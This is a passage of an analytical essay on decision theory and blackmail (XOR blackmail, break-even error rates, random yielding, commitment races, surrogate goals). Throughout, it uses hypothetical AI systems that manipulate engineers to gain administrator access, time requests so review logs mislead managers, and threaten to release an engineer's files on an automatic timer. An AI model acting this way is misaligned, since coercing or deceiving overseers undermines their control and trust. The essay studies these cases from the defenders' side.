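The other defence is ratification, a test proposed by Richard Jeffrey, who founded evidential decision theory. Eve supposes that she has already decided on an act, asks which act would be best given that decision, and goes ahead only if that is the same act. Yudkowsky and Soares say this fails too, because Eve pays even if she knows she is going to pay. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), a paper on weaknesses that an opponent could exploit in advanced AI systems, reaches the same conclusion.

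That conclusion depends on what the predictor foresees. Suppose Eve has decided to pay but considers changing her mind at the last second. If the predictor foresees her final act, including any last-second change, refusing would still mean that she has termites, so she sticks to paying. If it foresees only her decision, she can infer from her decision to pay that the house is sound, and she would then rather keep the $1,000. In that case paying fails the test, but refusing passes because an owner who has decided to refuse knows that she has termites and gains nothing by paying.

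The letter is about what the owner will do, which favours Yudkowsky and Soares. The other reading would let Eve refuse to pay, but they point out that ratification can also make her take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. She would then give up the million dollars that attracts many people to her theory.

A third way to stop Eve paying is to convince her that there is no chance she will pay, so that she can't consider it. Yudkowsky and Soares repeat James Joyce's objection that whoever convinces her must already have worked out the right answer, so her theory has contributed nothing. Work on repairs continues in Khan's *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023), which builds on a theory by Simon Huttegger in which deliberation brings evidential and causal reasoners to the same choice.

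### Why Carl and Fiona refuse

Carl can justify refusing without relying on a policy or a reputation. Any termites came before his decision, so he treats the chance of termites as fixed and sees that paying would leave him $1,000 poorer with or without them.

Fiona also takes the prediction into account, so she reasons that a different answer could have changed whether the letter came, but not whether the house has termites. Paying would therefore only change the circumstances in which the letter came, at a cost of $1,000 each time.

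If Carl and Fiona each receive the letter, have termites and refuse to pay, they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Carl says he would still have received the letter and had termites, and would have lost another $1,000. His answer implies that the infallible predictor would have made a mistake. Fiona says the predictor would have foreseen the payment and never sent the letter.

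With the letter in her hand, Fiona doesn't rule out that she is in a world with a letter and no termites, although a refuser can never be in that world. Soares accepts this odd consequence of her reasoning, writing that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". The defense is that to decide whether to write to Fiona when her house is sound, the predictor has to imagine her there, holding the letter. The imagined Fiona refuses, which would make the letter false, so an honest predictor can't send it.

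Carl gets the same result without any of this, so XOR blackmail counts against Eve's theory but gives no reason to prefer Fiona's to his.

### The case for Eve

Evidentialists deny that managing the news is a mistake. Gallow (2020), in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, quotes Jeffrey's argument that there is no real difference between preferring something as news and preferring it as an act, since "you make the news". Ahmed (2021), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, also recommends thinking about what decisions reveal instead of what they cause.

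Lewis also accused the theory of admiring the ostrich, which supposedly hides its head to avoid seeing danger. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) report Ahmed's reply in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. He says the charge has several meanings, some of which apply to every standard theory and others not even to Eve's. Ahmed would reserve the word for someone who tampers directly with their own beliefs, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. Eve wouldn't take the pill, because learning that she had taken it would not be evidence that things were going well. Nor does she deceive herself about the termites, since she correctly believes when she pays that her house is sound.

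An evidentialist can also ask who ends up richer. If 1,000 stock-trading systems pay and 1,000 refuse, with four scandals in each group, then 996 payers receive letters and lose $100 million each. Only four refusers receive letters, but they lose $150 million each. So among systems that receive a letter, payers do better by $50 million each. Ahmed and Huw Price defend taking one box in Newcomb's problem with the same form of argument. They argue that people who take one box get more on average, and that everybody can see in advance that they will.

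But the letters don't arrive at random. The researcher writes to payers when all is well and to refusers when it isn't, so comparing only the systems that received letters means comparing lucky payers with unlucky refusers. Counting all 2,000 systems reverses the result, with payers losing an average of $100.2 million and refusers $0.6 million. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* connects failures like this with Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

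Even the full count may not settle which theory is right. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, observes that for almost any two theories, someone can construct one case where the first does better on average and another where the second does. Ahmed has a case where Carl does worse, and Soares and Levinstein use it too, although they reject both theories. Death has predicted whether you will go to Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and he will be waiting in the city he predicted. He is never wrong, unless you pay $1 for a truly random coin and let it decide, which gives you an even chance of survival. Your life is worth $1,000 to you. Carl thinks his choice doesn't affect where Death will be, so one of the two cities must offer at least an even chance, worth $500 or more. The coin is worth only $499 after its price, so he declines it, whereas Eve buys it.

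Isaacs and Levinstein answer with a case that needs no predictor. Captors toss a fair coin and will torture their prisoner, John, if it lands tails. Before any torture, they show him two flashes of light and erase his memory in between. Each flash is either red or green, with a 90% chance of red if the coin landed tails and a 10% chance if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later flash is also red, and he knows that he will make the same choice each time.

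If John is someone who pays, the light he sees may be red only because he paid earlier, so it is weaker evidence of tails. One version of the case makes the flashes differ in brightness, to avoid a dispute about how to reason after losing one's memory. In that version, the chance of torture given a red flash is 86.7% if he pays and 90% if he doesn't, so under evidential decision theory he should pay. But the captors torture payers exactly as often as everyone else. Paying only adds red lights, which makes each one weaker evidence that he will be tortured.

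Isaacs and Levinstein think that XOR blackmail supports the same charge, but that John's case is stronger because it requires only that he can predict himself. They admit that a ratification test would plausibly change the verdict, but they distrust such tests because the tests sometimes rule out every available act.

Eve's best defence may be to decide before any letter comes, since she goes wrong only by deciding afresh once it arrives. Beforehand, a policy of paying gives her no evidence about whether there is a scandal. She therefore compares the average losses, $100.2 million if her policy is to pay and $0.6 million if it is to refuse, and chooses to refuse. As in Mechanical Blackmail, she would bind herself to that choice in advance if she could.

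### What refusing changes

Yudkowsky, writing as EY in *termite dilemma*, objects to calling this blackmail. In his version, the predictor says in the letter that she did not put the termites there. He adds that a refuser who receives the letter gets a valuable free warning, because the predictor writes to refusers only when they have termites. She might write to them to build her reputation for honesty among people like Eve. A refuser should keep the $1,000 and call an exterminator.

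Extortion requires a threat of harm, and XOR blackmail contains none. A policy of refusing reduces the number of demands (from 996 to four in every 1,000 cases, using the stock-trading figures), but it doesn't prevent any scandals. Refusing also never puts the refuser at risk, however often the predictor makes mistakes. In Mechanical Blackmail, by contrast, a refuser whom the blackmailer misjudges loses $1,000,000. XOR blackmail therefore supports a rule against paying for good news, but gives little support to the idea that refusing threats prevents them.

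That rule could still matter to the people who oversee AI systems. Suppose an AI system monitors a company's customer database, and a fault corrupts some records one night in every hundred. The system doesn't cause these faults and can't repair them. It is trying to get administrator access, which the engineer on duty can grant for a day at a time, and it predicts the engineers accurately. One morning it sends the engineer a message saying that it has checked the records and is writing because exactly one of two things is true: the records are intact and the engineer will grant access, or the records are corrupt and the engineer will refuse.

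The engineer has good reason to trust the message, so granting access looks like proof that nothing is wrong. Over 1,000 nights, an engineer who always grants access will receive 990 such messages and hand over access each time. On the other ten nights, the records are corrupt and no message comes. An engineer who always refuses will receive ten messages and find corrupt records each time. The records are corrupt on ten nights in either case, but the second engineer never hands over access and can use the message as a reliable alarm, provided they check the records after each refusal.

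A system could produce the same effect without explaining any rule or predicting anyone perfectly. Suppose it has noticed that one engineer, Anna, nearly always grants requests and another, Ben, nearly always refuses. It asks Anna for access after good nights and Ben after bad ones. A manager who later reviews the requests will find that the records were nearly always intact when an engineer granted access and corrupt when an engineer refused. Every entry in the log is accurate, but the pattern comes entirely from the system's choice of when to ask each engineer. To see this, the manager must also count the mornings without a request, which include all of Anna's bad ones. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* warns that someone could use the same trick on an AI system that reasons like Eve, and get it to do almost anything by planting a false pattern in the data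 it learns from.

Now suppose that the system *can* corrupt the records, and does so whenever it foresees a refusal. Carl still refuses when the message comes, because by then the records are already either intact or corrupt. Fiona's choice is harder, because her answer now affects the records. If the system corrupts them only when it expects to gain access by doing so, her refusal protects them. If it corrupts them after every predicted refusal, whether or not it gains anything, an engineer who always refuses will always find the records corrupt.

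## How accurate the threatener must be, and how often a target can yield

A perfect predictor never sends Fiona a letter, so she loses nothing by having a policy of refusing. Real threateners misjudge people, so whether a target still loses less by refusing than by yielding depends on how often threateners make mistakes and how much the target loses each time.

### When refusing costs the target less

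Suppose a threatener demands *D* and will cause a loss of *L* if the target refuses. Assume that a target whose policy is to pay always receives the threat, and let *q* be the chance that a target whose policy is to refuse receives it anyway. The payer loses *D*, and the refuser loses *qL* on average. Refusing is therefore cheaper when

*qL* < *D*, which is the same as *q* < *D*/*L*.

The ratio *D*/*L* is the break-even error rate. If a target with a policy of refusal still has this chance of being threatened, it loses the same amount on average as it would with a policy of yielding.

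In Mechanical Blackmail, *D* is $1,000 and *L* is $1,000,000, so the break-even error rate is 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer with a 0.09% chance of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay. Refusing then costs $900 on average, so Fiona refuses, even when she holds a letter that she knows was sent by mistake. Their paper gives 0.011% as the error rate at which Fiona pays. That can't be right, because refusing would then cost only $110 on average, less than the $1,000 demanded. They probably meant 0.11%, which would make the average cost $1,100.

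Carl would make the same calculation if he could choose a rule and show it to the blackmailer beforehand. The break-even error rate therefore matters to any overseer who sets a policy in advance, whichever theory they prefer.

The engineer with the damaging files loses 2 by yielding and 10 if the files are released, so the break-even error rate is one in five. If the engineer thinks the system has only an even chance of carrying out its threat, the average loss from refusing is 5, and the break-even rate rises to two in five.

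The assumption that payers always receive threats makes refusal look better than it may be. If payers receive a threat only half the time, they lose half as much on average, and the break-even error rate also halves. If the threatener approaches payers and refusers equally often, refusing leaves a target better off only when the harm is smaller than the demand, and in that case nobody would pay anyway.

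The break-even error rate also shrinks as the threatened harm grows. *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, an essay defending FDT, discusses a blackmailer who demands $1, threatens a loss of $1,000,000, and misjudges refusers once in a googol cases (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). Here refusing is cheaper on average, and it would remain so as long as the blackmailer erred less than once in a million cases. If the demand is $1,000 and the threatened damage is $10 billion, refusing is cheaper only if the blackmailer errs less than once in ten million cases.

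Nobody could check that a real threatener is this accurate. To be 95% confident of an error rate below one in a million, someone would have to observe about three million refusers, none of whom received a threat. Even a slight suspicion that the threatener isn't predicting anything can make paying the better choice under FDT. Suppose the target in Mechanical Blackmail is 99% sure that the blackmailer never errs, but thinks there is a 1% chance that she sends the letter to everybody. A refuser then has a 1% chance of receiving it, so refusing costs $10,000 on average, compared with $1,000 for paying.

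FDT will therefore often recommend yielding when the demand is small and the threatened harm is catastrophic, unless the threat is hard to believe or yielding would do more damage than it first appears. For example, if a threatener can come back a thousand times for another dollar, a policy of paying costs $1,000. The harm that yielding does to other people also counts against it.

A threatener who understands this calculation can also use it to set a price. A target who pays whenever paying is cheaper will pay anything up to *qL*, so a blackmailer with a 1% error rate could demand almost $10,000 in Mechanical Blackmail. A less accurate predictor can demand more, which gives threateners a reason to seem careless.

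### When a threat is worth making

Now take the threatener's side. Let *k* be the cost of making a threat, *c* the further cost of carrying it out, and *x* the chance that the target concedes. Suppose the concession is worth *D* to the threatener as well, and that the threatener always carries out the threat after a refusal. A threat then earns *xD* − (1 − *x*)*c* − *k* on average. This is more than zero only when

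*x* > (*c* + *k*)/(*D* + *c*).

If *D* is 20, *c* is 1 and *k* is 0, the threshold is 1/21, or just under 5%. One concession worth 20 offsets twenty refusals that each lose the threatener 1. In the engineer's case, the AI system gains 5 if the engineer yields and loses 2 if it has to release the files, so it needs a chance of success above 2/7, or about 29%.

When the threshold is this low, refusing protects no one unless the threatener predicts very accurately. In this example, *D* is still 20 and *c* is still 1, the threatened harm *L* is 200, and half of all targets would concede. The threatener studies each target and predicts whether they would concede or refuse, with equal accuracy for both groups.

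| Accuracy of the predictions | Whom the threatener threatens | Average loss with a policy of conceding | Average loss with a policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a guess) | Everyone | 20 | 200 |
| 95% | Everyone | 20 | 200 |
| 96% | Those it expects to concede | 19.2 | 8 |
| 99% | Those it expects to concede | 19.8 | 2 |

At 95% accuracy, one in twenty of the people whom the threatener expects to refuse would concede. That is slightly above 1/21, so the threatener still gains by threatening them, and refusers get no protection. At 96%, it threatens refusers only when it mistakes them for people who would concede, and refusing becomes much the better policy.

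The engineer's case is easier because the system would lose more from a failed threat. If half of all engineers would yield, the system stops threatening those it expects to refuse once its predictions are more than 71% accurate. But engineers lose less by refusing than by yielding only when accuracy is above 83%, because below that the system still threatens too many refusers by mistake.

If the system can't tell which engineers would yield, it makes no threats as long as fewer than two in seven would. A laboratory with 100 engineers could therefore employ up to 28 who would give in and still receive no threats. Once the system learns which engineers would give in, it can threaten only them.

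### Yielding just rarely enough

A single target who sometimes yields can have the same effect on a threatener as a workforce in which some people yield. In *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Mikhail Samin proposes that a target should give in at random, with a probability just low enough that the threatener loses on average by making a threat. The threatener then has no more reason to make a threat than if the target always refused, but a target who is threatened anyway will sometimes avoid the harm.

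Samin takes the idea from a rule that Yudkowsky (2016), in *ultimatum game*, suggested for a well-known bargaining experiment. One person proposes how to divide $10, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair but the proposer offers only $4. Under the rule, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below five in six, so the proposer, who would keep $6, gets slightly less than $5 on average and would have done better to offer $5. Rejecting every offer below $5 would also discourage low offers, but then two people whose ideas of a fair share differed by one cent would both get nothing.

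Samin applies this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If neither swerves, each loses 100. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything. Samin assumes that the fair solution is to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 2 to each driver on average. Against a driver who has committed to going straight, Samin would swerve 97% of the time. The committed driver then gets slightly less on average than the coin toss would have given. Samin loses about 4 on average, whereas a driver who never gave in would lose 100.

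For extortion, the target's probability of yielding must stay below the threatener's threshold, (*c* + *k*)/(*D* + *c*). In Mechanical Blackmail, publication would cost the blackmailer $1,000,000, so the threshold is just above 99.9%. If the target pays 99.9% of the time, the blackmailer loses an average of $1 per letter sent. The target loses an average of $1,999 per letter received, compared with $1,000,000 under a policy of always refusing. If the blackmailer knows the target's policy and cares about averages, this policy raises the break-even error rate from 0.1% to about 50%.

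Most of that gain arises because the blackmailer would lose an enormous amount by carrying out her threat. When *D* is 20, *c* is 1 and *L* is 200, the target can yield only about 4.7% of the time without making threats worthwhile. Yielding that often reduces the average loss from a threat by about 4%. If an AI system already faces shutdown and has nothing more to lose, *c* and *k* are close to zero, and its target can hardly ever yield.

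The target must also know roughly what the threatener stands to gain and lose. Samin advises a target who knows nothing about this to refuse outright, and otherwise to keep the probability of yielding low enough to be safe. For engineers who can't read a system's goals, this comes close to always refusing. They may also face several systems with different payoffs. If they can't tell which one is threatening them, the probability of yielding has to be low enough to deter the system that risks least.

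Another difficulty is that the threatener may be able to repeat a demand after a refusal without carrying out the threat. If the target yields with a probability of 4.7% each time, the threatener has a better than even chance of getting what it wants within fifteen demands. The target could avoid this by making one random choice for the whole dispute and keeping to it. In bargaining, though, that would mean rejecting better offers that the other side had honest reasons to make. A reader of Samin's post gives the example of someone who comes back with more money after their deal falls through and the alternatives prove worse than expected. The reader sees no way to accept such offers without also rewarding people who start low on purpose.

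Even a well-chosen probability has no effect unless the threatener believes it. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how its author, who ran a risk analytics team at a financial technology company, tried something similar before a performance review. The author told a manager that the chance of staying was 100% after the best rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% after a formal warning plan. The rating was average, a ten-sided die came up 6, and the author stayed. The author admits deliberately hiding the roll from the manager, because a bad result would have revealed the job search too early, but had offered to use a random number generator that the manager could check afterwards.

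That story shows that a manager used to thinking about risk may accept such an announcement, but it is no evidence that the announcement improved the rating. A commenter correctly points out that announcing probabilities gives the other side no more reason to make a fair offer than announcing a fixed minimum would, and may tempt an optimist to make a low offer in the hope that it will be accepted. The case for random yielding is that it avoids damage after a threat, not that it deters threats better.

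Rolling the die in secret would be a serious weakness for an engineer facing extortion. The engineer could give in out of fear and say that the die had come up that way, and a system that foresaw this would expect more yielding than the policy allowed. The engineer could tie the decision to something public, such as the next day's lottery numbers, but everyone could then see that chance decided whether the harm happened. Another reader of Samin's post asks how anyone could announce such a policy without being accused of "gambling with lives". Refusing every time may lead to more harm, but a safety board would find it far easier to defend.

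Samin describes the proposal as what an agent would do under logical decision theory, a family of theories that includes FDT and UDT. But according to *ultimatum game*, nobody has formally derived a solution to the bargaining problem from such a theory. A commenter on Samin's post, influenced by work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict involving AI, objects that a threatener has just as much reason to ignore the target's policy as the target has to ignore the threat.

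### Threats that refusal does not deter

If threats cost nothing to make or carry out, the threshold is zero, and any chance of a concession makes them worthwhile. Threats sent by email come very close to this. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (2019) examined 4.3 million messages whose senders typically claimed to have hacked the recipient's device and recorded something embarrassing, and demanded payment in bitcoin. Of the 12,533 payment addresses in these messages, only 245 had received any money. But sending a million such messages costs only $100 to $500, so a spammer who asks for $500 at least recovers that cost if one recipient in a million pays.

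These spammers also made little attempt to predict how individuals would respond. They asked for more money in English than in most other languages, but they didn't ask for more when they had the recipient's password. Someone who has resolved never to pay will get the same message as everyone else. Refusing is still sensible because the sender probably has no recording. About half of the sampled passwords had appeared in public data breaches, so quoting one proves very little.

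When *c* is small, overseers can make a threat less attractive by penalizing the threat itself. With *D* at 20 and *c* at 1, a penalty of 4 for every threat raises the threshold from 1/21 to 5/21. The threatener incurs the penalty whether or not the target yields, provided that someone detects the threat.

Other threateners profit from the harm. *Should the Ransomware be Paid?* (2020) models an attack with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and includes two types of hacker. One type earns only the ransom, while the other also gains something when the victim declines to pay, as a hacker might by selling stolen data. If that gain exceeds the cost of the attack, this second type will attack even a victim who is certain to refuse. Paying may not end the harm either, because in the model the second type can collect the ransom and still profit from the attack.

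A threatener can also benefit from carrying out a threat if doing so improves its reputation. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of mafia members, who may gain respect and authority this way. According to the essay, the effect on a threatener's reputation is probably bad in most cases, but this is far from clear. If the gain in reputation outweighs the threat's other disadvantages, refusing gives the threatener the opportunity it wants to carry out the threat.

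Finally, some threateners can't predict the target or don't try. A reader of Samin's post points out that a driver should swerve to avoid a rolling boulder or a charging animal, since neither can predict what the driver will do. Samin agrees, as long as swerving doesn't lead to more boulders, but wouldn't swerve for a boulder that somebody set rolling because they expected drivers to swerve. The driver therefore has to tell the two kinds of boulder apart, which is hard because anyone who pushes one has a reason to make it look natural.

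Ransomware gangs often choose victims without knowing whether they will pay. Galinkin (2021), in *Winning the Ransomware Lottery*, compares each attack to buying a lottery ticket. He estimates that an attack costs $4,200: $3,000 for the ransomware, $400 for access to victims' machines and $800 for a program that installs the ransomware. Surveys at the time suggested that 54% of attacks succeeded in locking the data and that 56% of those victims paid, so about 30% of attacks led to a payment. The average payment was between $170,404 and $312,493, depending on the source. At these figures, attacks stop being profitable only if the share of those victims who pay falls to 4.6% using the lower average payment, or 2.5% using the higher one. Galinkin expects that the risk of arrest would drive attackers into other work somewhat sooner.

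One company's decision to refuse barely changes that share. A company that refuses is as likely to be attacked as one that pays, so if it considers only its own losses, it should pay whenever the ransom is less than the damage and it can expect the gang to unlock the files. Fiona would also take into account every other victim who reasons as she does. Yudkowsky and Soares describe her spending $1,000 to vote because she and nine similar agents will each win $1,000,000 if all ten vote. For ransomware attacks to stop being profitable, more than nine in ten of the victims who now pay would have to refuse along with her.

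Galinkin puts more hope in off-site backups, which reduce *L* by letting a company restore its files without the gang's help. If restoring the files costs less than the ransom, the company will refuse to pay, whatever its decision theory and whether or not the gang predicted the refusal. An engineer can do something similar by keeping private files off any server that the AI system can read.

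## When the threatener commits first

An engineer who can't cancel a shutdown is safe only if the AI system takes this into account when deciding whether to make a threat. The system could instead commit in advance to threatening every engineer, even those who can't yield, and to releasing the files whenever one refuses. An engineer who can still yield is then better off yielding.

Committing to refuse regardless works against a threatener that adapts, and a threatener can use the same kind of commitment against a target that adapts. The reader of *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* who raised this symmetry thinks something may still break it, such as cooperation between targets, but that other factors might favour threateners. One such factor appears in the engineer's case, where the system making the threat loses only 2 if both sides commit, while the engineer loses 10.

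### The Baron and the Countess

In *The Blackmail Equation*, Stuart Armstrong describes a model of this contest that Yudkowsky had presented at a workshop. Baron Chastity has had an affair with the Countess of Rectitude and threatens to reveal it unless she pays him. Each of them loses 100 if he reveals it, and the payment moves 10 from her to him.

| | Countess pays | Countess doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
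| Baron reveals the affair | Baron −90, Countess −110 | Baron −100, Countess −100 |
| Baron stays silent | Baron +10, Countess −10 | Both 0 |

The Baron acts after the Countess, so he can adopt a tactic, meaning a rule for responding to whatever she does. He has four.

| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she doesn't | Her best reply | Baron, Countess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | Reveals | Silent | Don't pay | 0, 0 |
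| Blabbermouth | Reveals | Reveals | Don't pay | −100, −100 |
| Not-a-word | Silent | Silent | Don't pay | 0, 0 |
| Blackmail | Silent | Reveals | Pay | +10, −10 |

Each has to predict the other, which looks as if it could go on forever. The Baron avoids this by supposing, for each of his tactics, that the Countess already knows it and can't change it. He works out her best reply to each and picks the tactic that leaves him best off, which is blackmail. Armstrong also writes the two as short programs. The Baron's program tries all four tactics on the Countess's program. Hers runs his only until it finds his tactic, then treats that tactic as a fact about the world.

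This works only if the Baron is right that she will treat his decision as fixed. Yudkowsky calls the Baron's position a superior epistemic vantage, and Newcomb's predictor has the same advantage over the person choosing boxes. Two agents can't both have this advantage over each other, because each would have to treat the other's choice as settled while making its own choice depend on the other's.

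The payoffs don't determine that the Baron commits first. The Countess could go through her own policies in the same way, with the Baron taking her choice as given. If she commits to never paying, blackmail gets him −100 and silence gets him 0, so he keeps quiet. She could even demand 10 from him, since exposure would hurt him just as much. If each commits to a policy before learning the other's, he reveals the affair and both lose 100.

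Armstrong also gives the Countess a brother, the Archduke, who promises to shoot the Baron if he blackmails her or tells anyone. Armstrong thinks the Archduke needs a superior vantage over the Baron. A reader replies that the Archduke only has to make blackmail unacceptable to the Baron and let both of them know it. A developer that retires any model it catches making threats would be in the Archduke's position, provided the model still had something to lose.

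### Whether anyone can be first

One reader of Armstrong's post sums up the lesson as "Who precommits first wins." Once the Baron has committed, the Countess gains nothing by committing too, since she expects him to reveal the affair anyway. Another reader answers that there is no "first", because an agent's source code already determines what it will do in every situation. Announcing a commitment can then only inform others of the agent's existing strategy.

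Their long argument turned out to be partly about words. Both accepted that a person can lack a resolution at ten o'clock and have it at eleven. The defender of "first" also narrowed the claim to say that the winner is whoever gets the other side to learn of a commitment before that side has made its own. Even then, this works only on someone who sees the news as a reason to make an exception, which a third reader would never do. This reader suggests that whenever you wish you could go back in time and commit yourself to something, you should do it, and Fiona follows much the same advice.

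Yudkowsky objected that the model didn't show that the Countess was helpless, because only a Countess built in a particular way can be blackmailed, and one built differently could decide not to pay no matter what the Baron did. He favoured the rule "respond to offers, not to threats". Armstrong answered that nobody had a decision procedure that reliably did this, so every procedure people could then design was defective.

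I think the reader who denies that there is a "first" is right about programs that never change, but this doesn't protect the Countess. Her code may always have been going to refuse, but if his was always going to blackmail, he will blackmail her and she will refuse. For people and companies, order does matter, and the engineer's company has to change the controls before the system sets its timer.

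Even then, a late commitment can sometimes work. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) discusses people who always carry out their threats and people who always ignore them. In his example, two people share a desert island, and one enslaves the other by repeatedly threatening to blow it up. The slave then becomes someone who visibly ignores threats. This ends the slavery, because the master must make a new threat each time and now has no reason to. But one day the master forgets this and threatens to blow up the island unless the slave brings him a coconut. The slave ignores the threat, and the master kills them both. Parfit thinks it was rational for the slave to become someone who ignores threats but irrational to ignore this one, which is close to Schwarz's view.

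The model also assumes that the Baron can bind himself and prove it. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* examines how AI systems might do this. Early writers imagined systems reading each other's source code, but current training methods produce systems about as hard to interpret as brains. A trusted arbitrator with far more computing power could check their intentions, though this might use more resources than the resulting agreements were worth. Simple automatic devices are easier to verify, because an outsider can understand the device without understanding the system that built it. The timer on the engineer's files is one such device, so an AI system may find it easier to prove that a threat is automatic than to prove anything else about itself.

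### Commitment races

If committing first is an advantage, both sides will hurry to do it. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes agents who choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and cowards, because they adapt to whatever incentives others have set up. Among such agents, the ones who commit early control the later ones.

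An agent commits "early" here if it has learned little about the others when it commits, regardless of the clock time. An agent can learn about an opponent's commitments by working out what the opponent will probably do, and a coward who learns of a commitment submits to it. Each agent is therefore safer if it commits before thinking the matter through, although all of them would do better if everyone thought first.

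The drivers in a game of chicken can both throw their steering wheels out of the window at the same moment. Kokotajlo gives a more elaborate example, in which two AI systems each resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Years later they meet and go to war. For example, suppose they are dividing 100 units of computing power and the first system can use only 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 33 and the second about 67, two-thirds of what each could have used. If each system demands the share its own standard gives it, the other will regard that demand as bullying.

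The files can be released even if neither side is reckless. Suppose the engineer's company is about to change the controls, and thinks there is a 15% chance that the system will set its timer before hearing of the change. The engineer's expected loss from going ahead is 1.5, compared with 2 from yielding to the threat that would otherwise come. The system, which hasn't heard of the change, thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the engineer can still yield, so its expected gain from setting the timer is about 0.3. Both decisions are sensible, but 15% of the time they lead to the files being released.

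Kokotajlo responds to the objection that threats and costly fights are rare among people by arguing that people are bad at making binding commitments. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She couldn't have followed through, but an AI system might be able to by altering its own code. He made these claims tentatively, though in 2020 he added that the problem was among the most important to think about.

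A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), argues that agents don't need to rush to commit first. An agent can refuse to look at the other side's commitment until it has finished making its own. It can also make its punishments proportionate. In the post's example, two sides each claim 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus half a point for every point its own share falls short of 51%. They end up with 47% each, so both lose only a little. Under the same rule, though, two sides that each claimed 60% would be left with 20% each.

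Days later, the post's author found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent would do better to add an exception and yield to opponents who had bound themselves without foreseeing it. The exception doesn't encourage these opponents to bind themselves, since they didn't know about it. But then binding oneself blindly is advantageous after all, and the race to commit first may start again.

### Whether updatelessness removes the race

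An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything, so learning that a threatener has committed shouldn't change its policy. Yudkowsky concludes that races to commit first happen only between agents who respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. If the responder in the $10 bargaining game follows his rule of sometimes rejecting unfair offers, a greedy proposer gains nothing by committing early.

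Martín Soto, who had worked on the theory of updatelessness, argued in 2024 that being updateless doesn't solve the problem. In a game of chicken, a driver who watches the other car and goes straight only if it swerves will never crash, but anyone who knows this plan can win by going straight. Letting your action depend on what you learn helps you respond well, but it also gives other people a way to control you. An updateless driver uses only early beliefs to decide how much their action should depend on what they learn.

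Those beliefs can be wrong. Suppose, using Samin's payoffs, that winning is worth 5 and a crash −100. A driver who is 98% sure that the other will give way expects 2.9 from committing to go straight, more than the 2 from a fair coin toss, so that driver commits. If both drivers are equally sure, both commit and they crash, although each chose the best policy given their beliefs.

Yudkowsky replied that updateless agents have no reason to avoid information, because they react to news as their earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said the earlier self still has to decide which news may change its actions, and agents with different starting beliefs will decide differently. Another critic pointed out that an opponent can exploit Yudkowsky's rule by checking what he considers fair and punishing him for any difference from its own standard. Yudkowsky would refuse that opponent too,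 so it would gain nothing from the trick, but he would lose money each time.

Soto's argument seems stronger to me. Yudkowsky's rule removes the benefit of committing first, but it prevents collisions only if opponents expect the rule and have roughly the same idea of fairness. Yudkowsky has conceded that there is a structural problem he doesn't know how to resolve, and that he was describing what a solution should look like. Dai has worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and doubts that it has a good solution even in theory.

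Kokotajlo has become somewhat more hopeful, for a different reason. Bullying is worthwhile only if enough targets give in, and most real agents, human or artificial, will have developed some resistance to exploitation through their history. A threatener who expects many targets to refuse has less reason to race to commit first.

### Commitments that can be taken back

Suppose two AI systems can each order a successor to demand 60% of some resource, and each takes a while to verify what the other has done. Both may commit to the demand before learning that the other has done the same. Each could include a condition that it will drop its demand if the two conflict, but the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an opponent who knows about this condition can exploit it by demanding more, so each system may prefer a commitment without one.

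One proposed protocol is meant to fix this with a compulsory delay. Everyone registers commitments with a shared authority, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records the time. A commitment can become binding only after a fixed period, such as one minute. Before then, its maker submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it. Someone who registered later may make that decision depend on what an earlier party decides, but not the other way round.

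In a game of chicken, Alice registers the commitment "I go straight" at one second past the hour, and Bob registers the same commitment a second later, before seeing hers. Bob then seals a decision to withdraw his commitment if Alice doesn't withdraw hers, and Alice seals a decision to keep hers. When the authority opens the sealed decisions, Bob's commitment lapses and he swerves.

The protocol avoids the crash by rewarding whoever registers first, and that may be the threatener. If the AI system registers its threat before the engineer's company registers its refusal, the engineer is in Bob's position. A threatener can also bind itself outside the protocol, for example with a private timer, and one that wants a reputation for ruthlessness may refuse to withdraw even if it committed second.

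### Surrogate goals

Other proposals try to reduce the damage when threats fail, rather than prevent the threats. Caspar Oesterheld suggested surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them a year later, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. An agent adopts a surrogate goal by having its successor care about something new slightly more than about what the agent itself values, so that threateners will target the new thing.

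Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to negotiate and fears that an attacker will threaten to erase its patient records. The hospital alters the system so that it ranks losing a meaningless file as slightly worse than losing the records. The system then gives in to threats against the file exactly as often as it would have given in to threats against the records. If erasing the file is also easier or less risky for the attacker, the attacker will threaten the file instead. When the system refuses and the attacker carries out the threat, the hospital loses only the meaningless file.

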